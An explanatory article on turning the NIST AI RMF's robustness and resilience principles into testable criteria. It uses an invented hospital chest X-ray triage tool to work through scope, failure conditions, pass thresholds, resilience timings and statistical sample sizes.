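# Turning the NIST AI Risk Management Framework's robustness and resilience principles into testable criteria

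## What the framework asks for and what it leaves open

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and standards, released version 1.0 in January 2023 under a mandate from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. The guide applies to AI systems of every kind in every sector and is voluntary, although some laws refer to it.

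NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is intended for "AI actors", the people and organisations that design, build, buy, deploy, operate or evaluate an AI system. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the vendor and the hospital are both AI actors. The vendor knows how it trained the model, and the hospital knows its own scanners, patients and staff. NIST concedes that developers often lack information about how customers will use what they sell.

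The Core, the working part of the guide, is also published online as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). It divides risk management into four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and trains its people. Under *map*, it establishes what the system is for, who will use it and where, what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable. *Measure* covers testing and tracking before release and during operation. Under *manage*, the organisation then decides whether to go ahead, what to fix, how to respond to incidents and when to switch the system off. The four functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome. NIST warns that they are not a checklist, and organisations may select among them.

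NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Robustness and resilience fall under two of them, "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". The other five are safety, fairness (with harmful bias managed), privacy protection, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. "Valid and reliable" is a necessary condition for trustworthiness. The characteristics can conflict, and NIST offers no formula for resolving these conflicts. In its view, the resolution depends on the values at stake in each setting.

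### Where robustness and resilience sit

NIST discusses robustness under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy, and resilience under the same heading as security. Of the two terms, only resilience appears in the names of the seven characteristics. NIST quotes its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness terms from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and adapts its definition of resilience from the same document.

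Robustness, which NIST also calls generalizability, is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Those circumstances include uses that nobody anticipated, and a robust system should also keep potential harm to people low when it operates in an unexpected setting. A tester has to measure this harm separately from the drop in performance, because a system can lose most of its usefulness in an unfamiliar setting and still do little harm, for instance by declining to answer. Even a slight drop in accuracy, however, can do a great deal of harm if the new errors affect the sickest patients.

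Suppose a hospital runs a tool that flags chest X-rays showing a suspected collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those images first. Robustness covers whether the tool still finds collapsed lungs on images from a new portable scanner, and how it behaves on a child's X-ray if its makers built it for adults.

Resilience has more parts. In NIST's wording, a resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or it can keep its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Graceful degradation means losing function in a limited, visible and safe way. A paragraph later, NIST describes resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A system may withstand, degrade or recover well without doing the other two. For example, software that crashes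 at the first fault but restarts within seconds recovers well but doesn't withstand faults. Because NIST joins the first two behaviours with "or", an organisation could claim resilience by showing only one of them. NIST also applies the term to the "ecosystems" around AI systems, so a test of the X-ray tool may need to cover the whole reading process, including what radiologists do when the flags stop arriving.

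NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct". Security includes resilience but also covers avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks, and it concerns confidentiality as well as function. If an intruder copies the X-ray model, the hospital has a security failure even though every patient still gets a correct flag. A power cut that takes the tool offline tests its resilience without involving an attacker. The distinction between resilience and robustness is less clear. NIST extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use" of the model or data, but unexpected use already belongs to robustness, so a maliciously altered X-ray could fall under either. The choice matters little as long as one named team tests for it. Otherwise, two teams may each assume the other has done so.

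### What MEASURE 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 require

Three subcategories of the *measure* function carry most of the weight for these two principles.

| Subcategory | Outcome | What the organisation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable; document the limits of its generalizability beyond the conditions of its development | The measures, the conditions and the level that counts as valid |
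| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluate safety regularly; demonstrate that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the risk tolerance and that it can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits | The risk tolerance, the meaning of "fail safely" and the metrics |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience, as the *map* function identified them | The events to test, the measures and any standard to reach |

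MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6 require an organisation to *demonstrate* something, which implies that the demonstration could fail, while MEASURE 2.7 requires it only to *evaluate and document*. A hospital that tests its X-ray tool, finds that it takes two days to recover from a server fault and records this has met the literal wording of MEASURE 2.7. Documentation is also enough for the second half of MEASURE 2.5, which requires a record of the system's limits but does not set how broad they must be. The word "robustness" occurs in only one of the 72 subcategories, MEASURE 2.6, where NIST says that safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring and response times for failures.

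Neighbouring subcategories supply some of the missing structure. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, and under MAP 3.3 it specifies the scope of application. MEASURE 2.3 calls for evidence from conditions similar to deployment, and MEASURE 1.1 for a record of whatever the organisation will not or cannot measure. For resilience, MANAGE 2.3 covers recovery from a previously unknown risk, and MANAGE 2.4 covers the mechanisms and responsibilities for disengaging or deactivating a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. An organisation that works through all of these will have a documented scope and tolerance, a test and a plan for failure, but it will have chosen every value in them itself.

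NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and users may adopt as many or as few suggestions as they like. Its *Measure* chapter is more specific about resilience than about robustness. For MEASURE 2.7, the suggestions include red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and metrics such as system downtime, incident response time and "time-to-bypass". These metrics have units, and a hospital could start recording most of them right away. For MEASURE 2.6, NIST suggests stress tests under high load and data drift, tests that recreate past incidents, and a record of the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely.

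The corresponding line for MEASURE 2.5 is "Establish or identify, and document robustness measures", but NIST names no measures there. It does list standard ways to express how much a result varies, such as confidence intervals and cross-validation, and it advises teams to check construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is named after. But a confidence interval only describes the uncertainty of a number that someone has already chosen to measure. The documentation prompts under MEASURE 2.3 include the question of how much distributional shift or drift from baseline performance is acceptable. Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it meets in use. A robustness test has to specify how much shift is acceptable, and NIST leaves that to the user.

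### Why NIST left the numbers out

The omission is deliberate. NIST writes that "human judgment should be employed" in choosing both the metrics for trustworthiness and their precise threshold values. When work on the framework began, NIST decided on a list of attributes, reprinted in an appendix, which required it to be voluntary, useful for any AI technology and any sector, compatible with any legal regime, and "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". A framework with those attributes cannot contain a pass mark. A miss rate tolerable in a spam filter would be indefensible in the X-ray tool, and banks, railways and hospitals already answer to regulators with their own rules, to which NIST defers.

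NIST also had a scientific reason, which was that in 2023 it saw no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses of AI. It warned that people can oversimplify a metric, game it or come to rely on it in unexpected ways, and that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. If NIST had published a robustness score then, suppliers would probably have optimised for it whether or not it measured anything that mattered to patients or customers. This is a good argument against one universal number, but a weaker one against a standard method for arriving at local numbers. The appendix of attributes lists "metrics" among the things that the framework should offer, but version 1.0 has none for robustness or resilience.

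An organisation using the framework has to choose the measures, decide which circumstances count, set a tolerance and justify these choices. NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones in doing this. A buyer may also find that the vendor measured risk by a method that does not match its own, or did not disclose the method.

Organisations' reports also become harder to compare. Suppose one hospital accepts the X-ray tool if it misses no more than 5 in 100 collapsed lungs on portable-scanner images, and another accepts up to 20 in 100 (both figures are invented). Each can document its tolerance, test against it and report that it has followed MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6. Both reports would be true, but a patient could not tell from them which hospital had the safer arrangement. NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet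 be readily applicable where an organisation cannot settle on a tolerance.

NIST has acknowledged much of this. Its Roadmap for the framework lists among its top priorities benchmarks, testbeds and standardised methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), as well as guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances and on trade-offs between characteristics. The Roadmap also lists finding out whether the framework works. The TEVV-Athlon, a draft evaluation framework on which NIST took comments until 6 October 2026, is part of the TEVV work.

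Another remedy is the profile, a version of the AI RMF adapted to one technology or sector. The best known is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) of July 2024, which NIST classes as cross-sectoral because many kinds of businesses use the same language models. It suggests actions for 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens. These include confabulation (confident false output), data privacy and information security, but not robustness or resilience. According to a summary by the AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research institutions, each action has an identifier and a list of the risks it addresses, and the actions appear in tables under the subcategories of the Core. The profile gives users more actions to consider but doesn't supply the missing measures, so users still have to decide what result is good enough. In April 2026, a profile for critical infrastructure was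 at the concept note stage.

### The text in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still in force, but NIST is revising it. Notices on the agency's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, and on the web edition of the text announce the revision without giving a version number or release date. The Playbook will follow once the framework is finished. Part of NIST's brief comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which directs the agency to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, is an obvious candidate for change. The three deletions do not concern the definitions of robustness and resilience or the wording of MEASURE 2.5 to 2.7, though NIST may well change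 more than the plan requires.

NIST's own pages offer no version 1.1 or 2.0, although some websites describe one as published. Under the numbering rule in version 1.0, a minor revision would be numbered 1.1 and a major one would change the first digit, so the eventual number will give some indication of how far the changes go. NIST IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is a preliminary draft of cybersecurity guidelines, although other sites present it as a method for measuring AI systems. It is organised by the outcomes of a separate NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, and covers protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks.

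NIST is also replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its communications, following an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to the page of its Information Technology Laboratory. The new term covers the same systems, since the laboratory now describes its more than 40 years of expertise as lying in "SI-related research". The framework is still called the "AI Risk Management Framework", even on the renamed topic page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017).

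For an organisation writing test criteria now, the practical risk in the revision is renumbering. If a contract or test plan cites only "MEASURE 2.6", a reader in two years may find a different sentence under that number. Citing the version number and quoting the wording avoids this problem.

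## Writing a principle as a criterion that can fail

A criterion states a metric, the test conditions, the threshold the system must reach, how certain the result must be, and what happens if the system falls short. "The X-ray tool is robust" states none of these, so no test result could contradict it. A hospital could test the following criterion, which uses invented figures, and the tool could fail it: "With 95% confidence, the tool flags more than 85% of collapsed lungs on images from portable machines, or the hospital does not use it for those images."

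NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV, provides the vocabulary for this step. It uses "testing" to mean measuring defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, which is one of many evaluation methods. Verification checks a system against its specification, which a vendor can do alone. Validation checks it against a particular use, so it needs someone who knows that use, in this case the hospital. NIST gives "valid/reliable" as an example of a concept that evaluators must first turn into measurable variables. It also warns that some objectives cannot become testable criteria.

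The X-ray tool resembles the pneumonia classifier described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter from an industry-supported non-profit. Requirements for such a classifier are relatively easy to write because its inputs and outputs are tightly constrained and its risks are well understood. A general-purpose chatbot accepts almost any input, and its developers find it much harder to list in advance what it can do or what could go wrong.

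### From operating scope to conditions

The first step is to define the operating scope, meaning the users, inputs, equipment and settings for which the organisation approves the system. Under MAP 1.1, NIST already expects organisations to record the system's purposes and uses, and the related assumptions and limitations. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reproduces Playbook actions that also include defining the system's operational conditions and limits, then monitoring for operation outside them. Engineers of automated vehicles call their version of this scope an operational design domain.

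Suppose the invented hospital approves its tool for frontal chest X-rays of adults, but not of children. The images come from the hospital's own fixed and portable machines and from a smaller hospital nearby, whose night-time X-rays it reads. Radiologists use the flags only to decide which images to read first.

The scope has to cover the whole system. NIST's outline gives the example of an organisation that defines "system security" as the security of the model alone. Its findings would leave out the infrastructure around the model and so would not reflect the security of the system. The hospital would make the same mistake if it tested the model on a vendor's computer and left out the network link, the software that orders the reading list and the radiologists who use it. The Frontier Model Forum wants the standard to treat models and systems separately for a related reason: developers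 add safeguards to a model before release that change how the product behaves.

Criteria with a narrow scope are easier to pass. A vendor whose tool does badly on X-rays from portable machines can exclude them, and the remaining results will look excellent. The hospital can guard against this by counting how many of last year's chest X-rays would have fallen within the proposed scope. If a third fall outside it, the tool may pass every robustness criterion and still be of limited use on the wards.

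The next step is to list hazards. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a responsible-AI toolkit for US defence projects, offers a starting list that includes adversarial attack, drift, data poisoning, human error, and unintended or malicious use. The hospital would add its own, such as a new detector, sicker patients or a server failure. Hazards that change the images or the patients lead to robustness conditions, while those that interrupt the service, like the server failure, call for a resilience test.

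No organisation can test everything on such a list. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations. NIST's outline describes a "combinatorial explosion" of elements and situations that evaluators might want to cover with finite time and money. A condition is worth testing if it is common, if errors under it do serious harm, or if there is a known reason why the system might fail there. It must also be possible to run the test. The Department of Defense's *DT&amp;E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, separates testability in principle from the ability to build a viable test programme. For example, a condition with only two cases of collapsed lung a year is testable in principle but provides too few cases for a viable test programme.

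The hospital settles on six conditions:

- Images from an outside hospital, where the equipment, the staff and the mix of patients all differ.
- Images from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to move. Many of these patients are lying down, and air around a collapsed lung is harder to see in that position.
- Images from an older detector, with less detail and contrast.
- Patients over 80, whose skin folds and existing lung disease can hide or imitate a collapsed lung.
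- Patients with chest tubes. A tube is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model may have learned to recognise the tube instead of the lung. A good result here means little unless the tool also does well on patients without tubes.
- Poorly positioned images, in which the patient has turned or part of the lung is missing.

### Four readings of "maintain its level of performance"

An undated NIST draft on AI measurement describes how evaluators can make a property measurable, either by formulating it as a mathematical objective or constraint or by devising some kind of "litmus test" of how far the system has that property. Whether the X-ray tool rejects a child's image could serve as a litmus test. The hospital can set a constraint on the tool's sensitivity for collapsed lungs, which is the share of true cases it flags. If the tool flags 88 of 100 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, its sensitivity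 is 0.88.

The hospital also needs a limit on false flags, because a tool that flagged every image would have a sensitivity of 1.0 but leave the reading list in its old order. It also has to set the cut-off for raising a flag before testing starts, and keep it the same in every condition unless the released product will vary it too.

NIST's phrase for robustness, "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", is harder to define precisely because it has at least four mathematical readings. Let S(c) be the sensitivity in condition c, S(0) the baseline sensitivity on the vendor's original test images, t a threshold, and d the largest acceptable drop.

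- Floor: S(c) > t for every condition c on the list.
- Limited drop: S(0) − S(c) ≤ d for every condition c on the list.
- Average: Σ w(c) × S(c) > t, where the weights w(c) add up to 1 and usually reflect how common each condition is.
- Worst case: min S(u) > t, where u ranges over a wider set of circumstances than the list, for example every combination of the listed conditions as well as each one alone.

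If the worst case covers only the listed conditions, it is the same test as the floor. They become different tests once the set also includes overlaps, such as patients over 80 X-rayed on a portable machine. The table compares three invented tools on two conditions and their overlap, with t = 0.85, d = 0.05 and equal weights.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
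| Portable machines | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Patients over 80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Over 80 and on a portable machine | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| **Floor** | pass | fail | pass |
| **Limited drop** | fail | pass | pass |
| **Average** | pass | pass | pass |
| **Worst case** | pass | fail | fail |

A different set of tools passes under each reading. Tool A finds more collapsed lungs than the others in every row, yet it is the only one to fail the limit on the drop, because its baseline was higher. Under that reading, a vendor could improve its result by reporting a worse baseline. Tool C passes three of the four tests but misses about a quarter of the cases among the oldest and sickest patients.

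The average is the most lenient criterion here and the least stable. If 90% of the weight moved to portable machines, Tool B's average would drop from 0.86 to 0.844 and the tool would fail, although nobody had changed it. The average can help a hospital estimate how many cases it will miss in a year, but it is a poor guarantee for a patient in a small group.

NIST's wording is ambiguous. "Its level of performance" suggests limiting the drop from the system's own baseline, while "a variety of circumstances" could mean each circumstance or all of them together. For the X-ray tool, the hospital chooses the floor, requiring sensitivity above 0.85 in each of the six conditions, because a missed collapsed lung does the same harm whether or not the tool is better in other conditions. The hospital can still track the drop as a warning sign. A fall from 0.97 to 0.87 on portable machines would pass,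 but someone should find out why it happened.

### Certainty, evidence and consequences

The hospital sees only a sample of the X-rays that the tool will process, and the tool can reach a sensitivity of 0.88 in a small sample even if its true sensitivity is below 0.85. The criterion therefore has to specify how sure the hospital must be. In this example, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval must lie above 0.85. This requirement largely determines how many X-rays the test needs.

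The hospital also needs to specify the evidence before the test begins. It decides that the images will come from the past 12 months, that the vendor must never have had access to them, and that two radiologists reading together will determine which ones show a collapsed lung. It records the software version, since the result applies only to that version. In its outline, NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound because the system and its surroundings can change. NIST also asks evaluators to report what they could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they made their main choices.

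A failed test should have a consequence agreed on beforehand. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) proposes a form of continuous assurance in which evidence is recorded as timestamped passes or fails, and success rates are combined upwards through a tree of tests. A failed check immediately creates an exception record and a duty to fix that branch. In the paper's example, however, the tree as a whole reaches 0.90 and passes even though its risk branch has failed. The exception stays on record, but a manager who looks only at the top of the tree could miss it. The average in the table above can hide a failure in the same way.

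The hospital decides that one failed condition is enough to restrict the tool. If the tool fails on images from portable machines, the hospital turns off flags for those images until a corrected version passes on new ones. The hospital can do this because the image file identifies the machine. The file doesn't record poor positioning, so the software cannot reliably exclude poorly positioned images, and failure on them has to block the release altogether. Working out the consequences of a failure can therefore expose a gap in the design before testing begins.

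### Resilience as a depth and three times

Resilience concerns an event and what follows it, so a single level of performance cannot capture it. Four quantities can:

- Depth of loss is the largest fall in performance, or in the share of images processed, after the event.
- Time to detect runs from the start of the event until a person or an alarm notices it.
- Time to a safe state runs from the start of the event until the system can no longer mislead anyone. For the X-ray tool, this means that the reading list has gone back to order of arrival and a notice tells radiologists that the flags are off.
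- Time to recover runs from the start of the event until performance is back above its threshold.

The distinction follows how security teams already divide their work. An abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents describes the four-phase cycle in the agency's incident guide, SP 800-61. Preparation is one phase, detection and analysis is another, and both come before containment and recovery. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, who wrote the abstract, calls the cycle proven but says organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their response plans.

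All three clocks should start when the event starts. If the recovery clock starts at detection, a team that takes three weeks to notice a fault and an hour to fix it can report a recovery time of one hour. The X-ray tool could well fail this way if a faulty software update left it online and processing every image but flagging almost no collapsed lungs. Downtime, one of the metrics in NIST's Playbook, would be zero. The depth of loss would be nearly total, and the time to detect would depend on whether anyone was counting flags.

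Each quantity needs its own threshold because the remedies differ. A second server shortens recovery from a crash but does nothing about a silent fault. Drift that builds up over months has no clear starting point, so timing has to start from an agreed marker, such as the first week in which sensitivity fell below its threshold.

### Uses that nobody anticipated

NIST includes unanticipated uses under robustness, but no list of conditions can cover them, because any use on the list has been anticipated. If the tool passes on all six conditions, that doesn't directly show how it would perform under a seventh. The tester can still measure several things.

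The hospital can test how the tool handles inputs outside its scope by feeding it children's X-rays, side views, abdominal images and damaged files, and counting how many it rejects instead of scoring. The hospital should keep some of these kinds secret from the vendor. Otherwise the vendor may build a filter for only the listed kinds, and the result will reveal little about how the tool handles other unfamiliar inputs. Even with secret kinds, the test covers only what the hospital's staff could think of.

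A criterion can also require a deliberate search for failures. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, asked NIST to distinguish assurance, which checks stated requirements, from adversarial discovery, which looks for unknown flaws. For autonomous systems, it suggested treating the simulated environment as a "thinking adversary" that learns which combinations of factors defeat the system. A hospital could more simply give two outside radiologists a week to find images that the tool gets badly wrong. The tool fails if they find one, but if they find none, the hospital has learned only that two experts did not succeed in a week, so the criterion has to state how much effort goes into the search.

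A third approach is to limit the harm whatever the cause. Suppose a radiologist must read every chest X-ray within four hours (an invented limit), whether or not the tool flags it. This rule protects a patient from a fault that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't depend on the tool being right. The hospital can test it by switching the flags off, or by scrambling them in a rehearsal with old images, and measuring the longest wait.

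The remaining surprises appear only in use. NIST (2026) says monitoring after deployment is necessary partly to track unforeseen outputs and drift, but the same report describes the methods and terminology for such monitoring as still immature. In June of that year, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency presents the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The same practical advice applies to robustness, so testing has to continue after release.

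### NIST's two attempts at a general method

NIST has worked on two documents that would help organisations write such criteria. The older one is the plan for a TEVV standard, which it released on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). NIST will write a preliminary version, which it calls a "zero draft", and hand it over to the private committees that write standards. The US committee, INCITS/AI, may then propose it to the international subcommittee for AI, after which NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. The standard is to cover terms, concepts and the process of setting requirements, but not specific technical methods, because NIST considers the field too unsettled. When NIST listed its zero drafts in August 2026, the TEVV text was still an outline, while a companion draft on documentation had reached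 its first public version.

Several commenters wanted more than a framework. TechNet argued that "simply stating that a model should be 'robust' or 'fair' is insufficient" and asked for a library of mathematically defined metrics from which organisations could choose. Such a library would clarify whether two vendors who both report "robustness" mean a floor or an average. It would not make their thresholds agree, but TechNet did not ask for that. TechNet also opposed a rigid checklist and praised NIST for not prescribing methods. Another request was for a severity scale modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. This would help set the consequence of failure, the last part of a criterion, since a dangerous failure should not be treated like a minor one.

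The US Chamber of Commerce made many of the same requests on the same day. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, asked NIST to move adversarial testing from an appendix to the core of the standard, and to add continuous monitoring, severity classes and examples from particular sectors. TechNet and the Chamber both represent business, so their agreement is little evidence of what patients or regulators would want. The Frontier Model Forum was more concerned about the limits of using one method for everything, and asked for separate guidance on general-purpose AI and a clear line between testing during development and testing to certify conformity with a standard. Hugging Face (2025), which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected to treating evaluation as only TEVV, because in its view evaluation also includes benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world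 impact.

NIST released the newer document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for comment on 7 August 2026. It gives organisations a method they can apply directly. Its four stages produce a custom assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, which tests a system through "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The document constructs one example assessment and adds practical guidance on carrying one out. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts the approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

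The stages are "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". A hospital could use them to evaluate the X-ray tool. In the first stage, it would state its objective, to find collapsed lungs sooner on all the machines it uses, and organise the evaluation around it. In the second, it would choose what to measure and build the tests. A trial on archived portable-machine images could be an Event, the software that scores the results a Tool, and sensitivity on those images part of a Block on robustness. The hospital would run the trial in the third stage and decide what the results justify in the fourth. The method sets the order of work and shows where each choice belongs, but the hospital would still have to choose the 0.85 and the six conditions itself.

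Marks (2026), an adviser on governance and risk, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. Marks notes that NIST uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation as a safeguard, including real-world testing. Marks concludes that compliance staff should ask what the evaluation proved instead of "Did the AI pass?"

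Even with that advice, the hospital needs a pass mark, because it must eventually switch the tool on or leave it off. If it sets no threshold beforehand, it will be tempted to choose one that suits the result. Marks objects more to the choice of criterion than to having one. He would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it did not test. For the X-ray tool, the untested cases would include every combination of the six conditions, such as patients over 80 on portable machines, for whom Tool C missed a quarter of the cases.

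## Setting thresholds and the size of the test

The hospital's criterion requires a sensitivity above 0.85 in each of six conditions, with 95% confidence. The 0.85 reflects the hospital's judgement of how many missed cases it will accept, and the 95% sets how often it is willing to approve a tool that falls short. These choices and the tool's real performance determine how many X-rays the test needs. Medical researchers often skip this step. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 126 published diagnostic studies, of which no more than 11% justified their sample size.

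### Where a threshold can come from

Korevaar and colleagues set thresholds by working out what happens to a patient after each kind of wrong result and how much of that harm is tolerable. Their example is a study of rules for deciding which children with a sore throat have a streptococcal infection. A missed infection can spread or cause complications, and several experts wanted such rules to find at least 80–90% of cases. The study's researchers settled on a minimum sensitivity of 85%. They derived the minimum specificity (the share of uninfected children the rule correctly clears) from a limit on antibiotic prescriptions. Of 100 children, 35 would have the infection, and about 30 of those would test positive and get antibiotics. The researchers would accept 40 prescriptions in total, which left 10 for the 65 uninfected children, or a specificity of about 85%.

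The hospital can reason the same way. Suppose it takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year within the tool's scope, and 2% of them, or 1,000, show a collapsed lung (all these figures are invented). If its doctors accept that 150 of those patients a year will wait in the ordinary queue, the tool has to flag 85% of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung. If its radiologists accept one false flag every two hours, or 4,380 a year, the specificity has to be about 0.91.

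A threshold of this kind is tied to something doctors and patients care about, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which assumption to dispute. But someone still has to decide how much harm is tolerable. In the sore-throat study, the specificity came from a calculation but the sensitivity came from expert opinion, and a rule at the bottom of the experts' range misses twice as many infections as one at the top.

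One way around that judgement is to require the tool to do at least as well as the people or procedures it replaces. This is fair to patients, whose real alternative is seldom a perfect reading, but staff may not accept it. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital where software for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. When the team then asked the radiology department what error rates were acceptable for this diagnosis, 44 staff members accepted, on average, errors in 11.3% of cases from humans but only 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had put the human error rate on a similar task at 10–14%, and the software's at 13%. The software would therefore have failed the limit staff set for it, despite performing about as well as humans.

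That was an informal poll at one morning meeting, so the exact gap means little. A larger study, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, had a similar result, with 64.1% of respondents wanting AI for disease screening to outperform the average specialist and 80.1% wanting the same of AI for decision support. A stricter limit for software is partly justified because one radiologist's blind spot affects only that radiologist's patients, while a fault in the tool recurs in every similar image. However, a hospital that waits for a tool better than its best specialist may leave patients with worse care than the rejected tool would have provided.

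Comparisons with current practice also require a good measurement of that practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends statistically robust baselines. Choosing a baseline for the X-ray tool is awkward because, without the tool, the hospital reads images in order of arrival, so there is no baseline sensitivity to compare with the tool's. The relevant comparison is how long patients with a collapsed lung wait with and without the tool. A tool that flagged only half of these patients could shorten their average wait while pushing the other half further down the list.

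A non-inferiority margin lets the tool be worse than its comparator, but by no more than an amount fixed in advance. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a reporting standard for dental research, accepts this approach alongside minimum values. A margin suits a tool that has other advantages. Lenskjold and colleagues, for example, ask whether slightly lower accuracy might be worthwhile if software relieves a shortage of radiologists. But the method does not determine the margin, so someone must still judge how much harm to tolerate. Margins can also accumulate. If each update may score 0.05 lower than the version before it, a tool that starts at 0.92 can fall to 0.77 in three updates without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

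Finally, a regulator may have set the threshold. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook, suggests following regulators' and professional bodies' risk criteria where they exist and developing a response plan where they don't. A regulator's threshold is the same for every vendor and hospital, which makes their reports comparable, and the regulator isn't selling a product. But the threshold has to cover many sites. If there were a national minimum for overall sensitivity, this hospital would still have to decide what to require for images from its portable machines. Vendors may also treat a legal minimum as a target.

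Whoever answers for the harm should set the threshold. In the hospital, that is the clinical leadership, advised by radiologists, emergency doctors and patients. Radiologists deal with the false flags and patients suffer from the missed cases, so a threshold set by either group alone would probably favour that group. The Copenhagen poll included secretaries and administrators but no patients. The vendor should provide an honest estimate of how well the tool performs, which determines the size of the test but should not influence the threshold. NIST advises organisations to review their risk tolerance as monitoring results come in. A hospital that changes its threshold after a review should apply the new one to the next test, not to results it has already seen.

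### How many cases one condition needs

Suppose the tool flags 122 of 136 collapsed lungs on portable-machine images, or 89.7%. It fails, because a tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.85 would do at least that well by luck about 7% of the time, and the hospital allows only 5%. With 123 flagged, the chance drops to about 4% and the tool passes. An equivalent rule is that the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true sensitivity still plausible given the result, must be above 0.85.

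The 5% is the false-approval rate, the chance of passing a tool that only just falls short. The hospital also wants a good tool to pass. Power is the chance that it does, and it depends on how good the tool really is. If p₀ is the threshold and p₁ the true sensitivity, the approximate number of true cases is:

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ and z₂ are values from the standard normal distribution: 1.645 for a one-sided error of 5% and 0.842 for 80% power. With p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.92, the test needs 136 cases. If 2% of images show a collapsed lung, the hospital has to collect about 6,800 images to find that many. For the sore-throat rules, Korevaar and colleagues use the same 0.85 and 0.92 but ask for 90% power, which requires 179 cases.

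Because the gap between p₁ and p₀ enters as a square, small differences in the tool's real performance change the size of the test a great deal:

| True sensitivity | True cases for 80% power | Images at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 0.92 | 136 | 6,800 |
| 0.90 | 283 | 14,150 |
| 0.88 | 824 | 41,200 |

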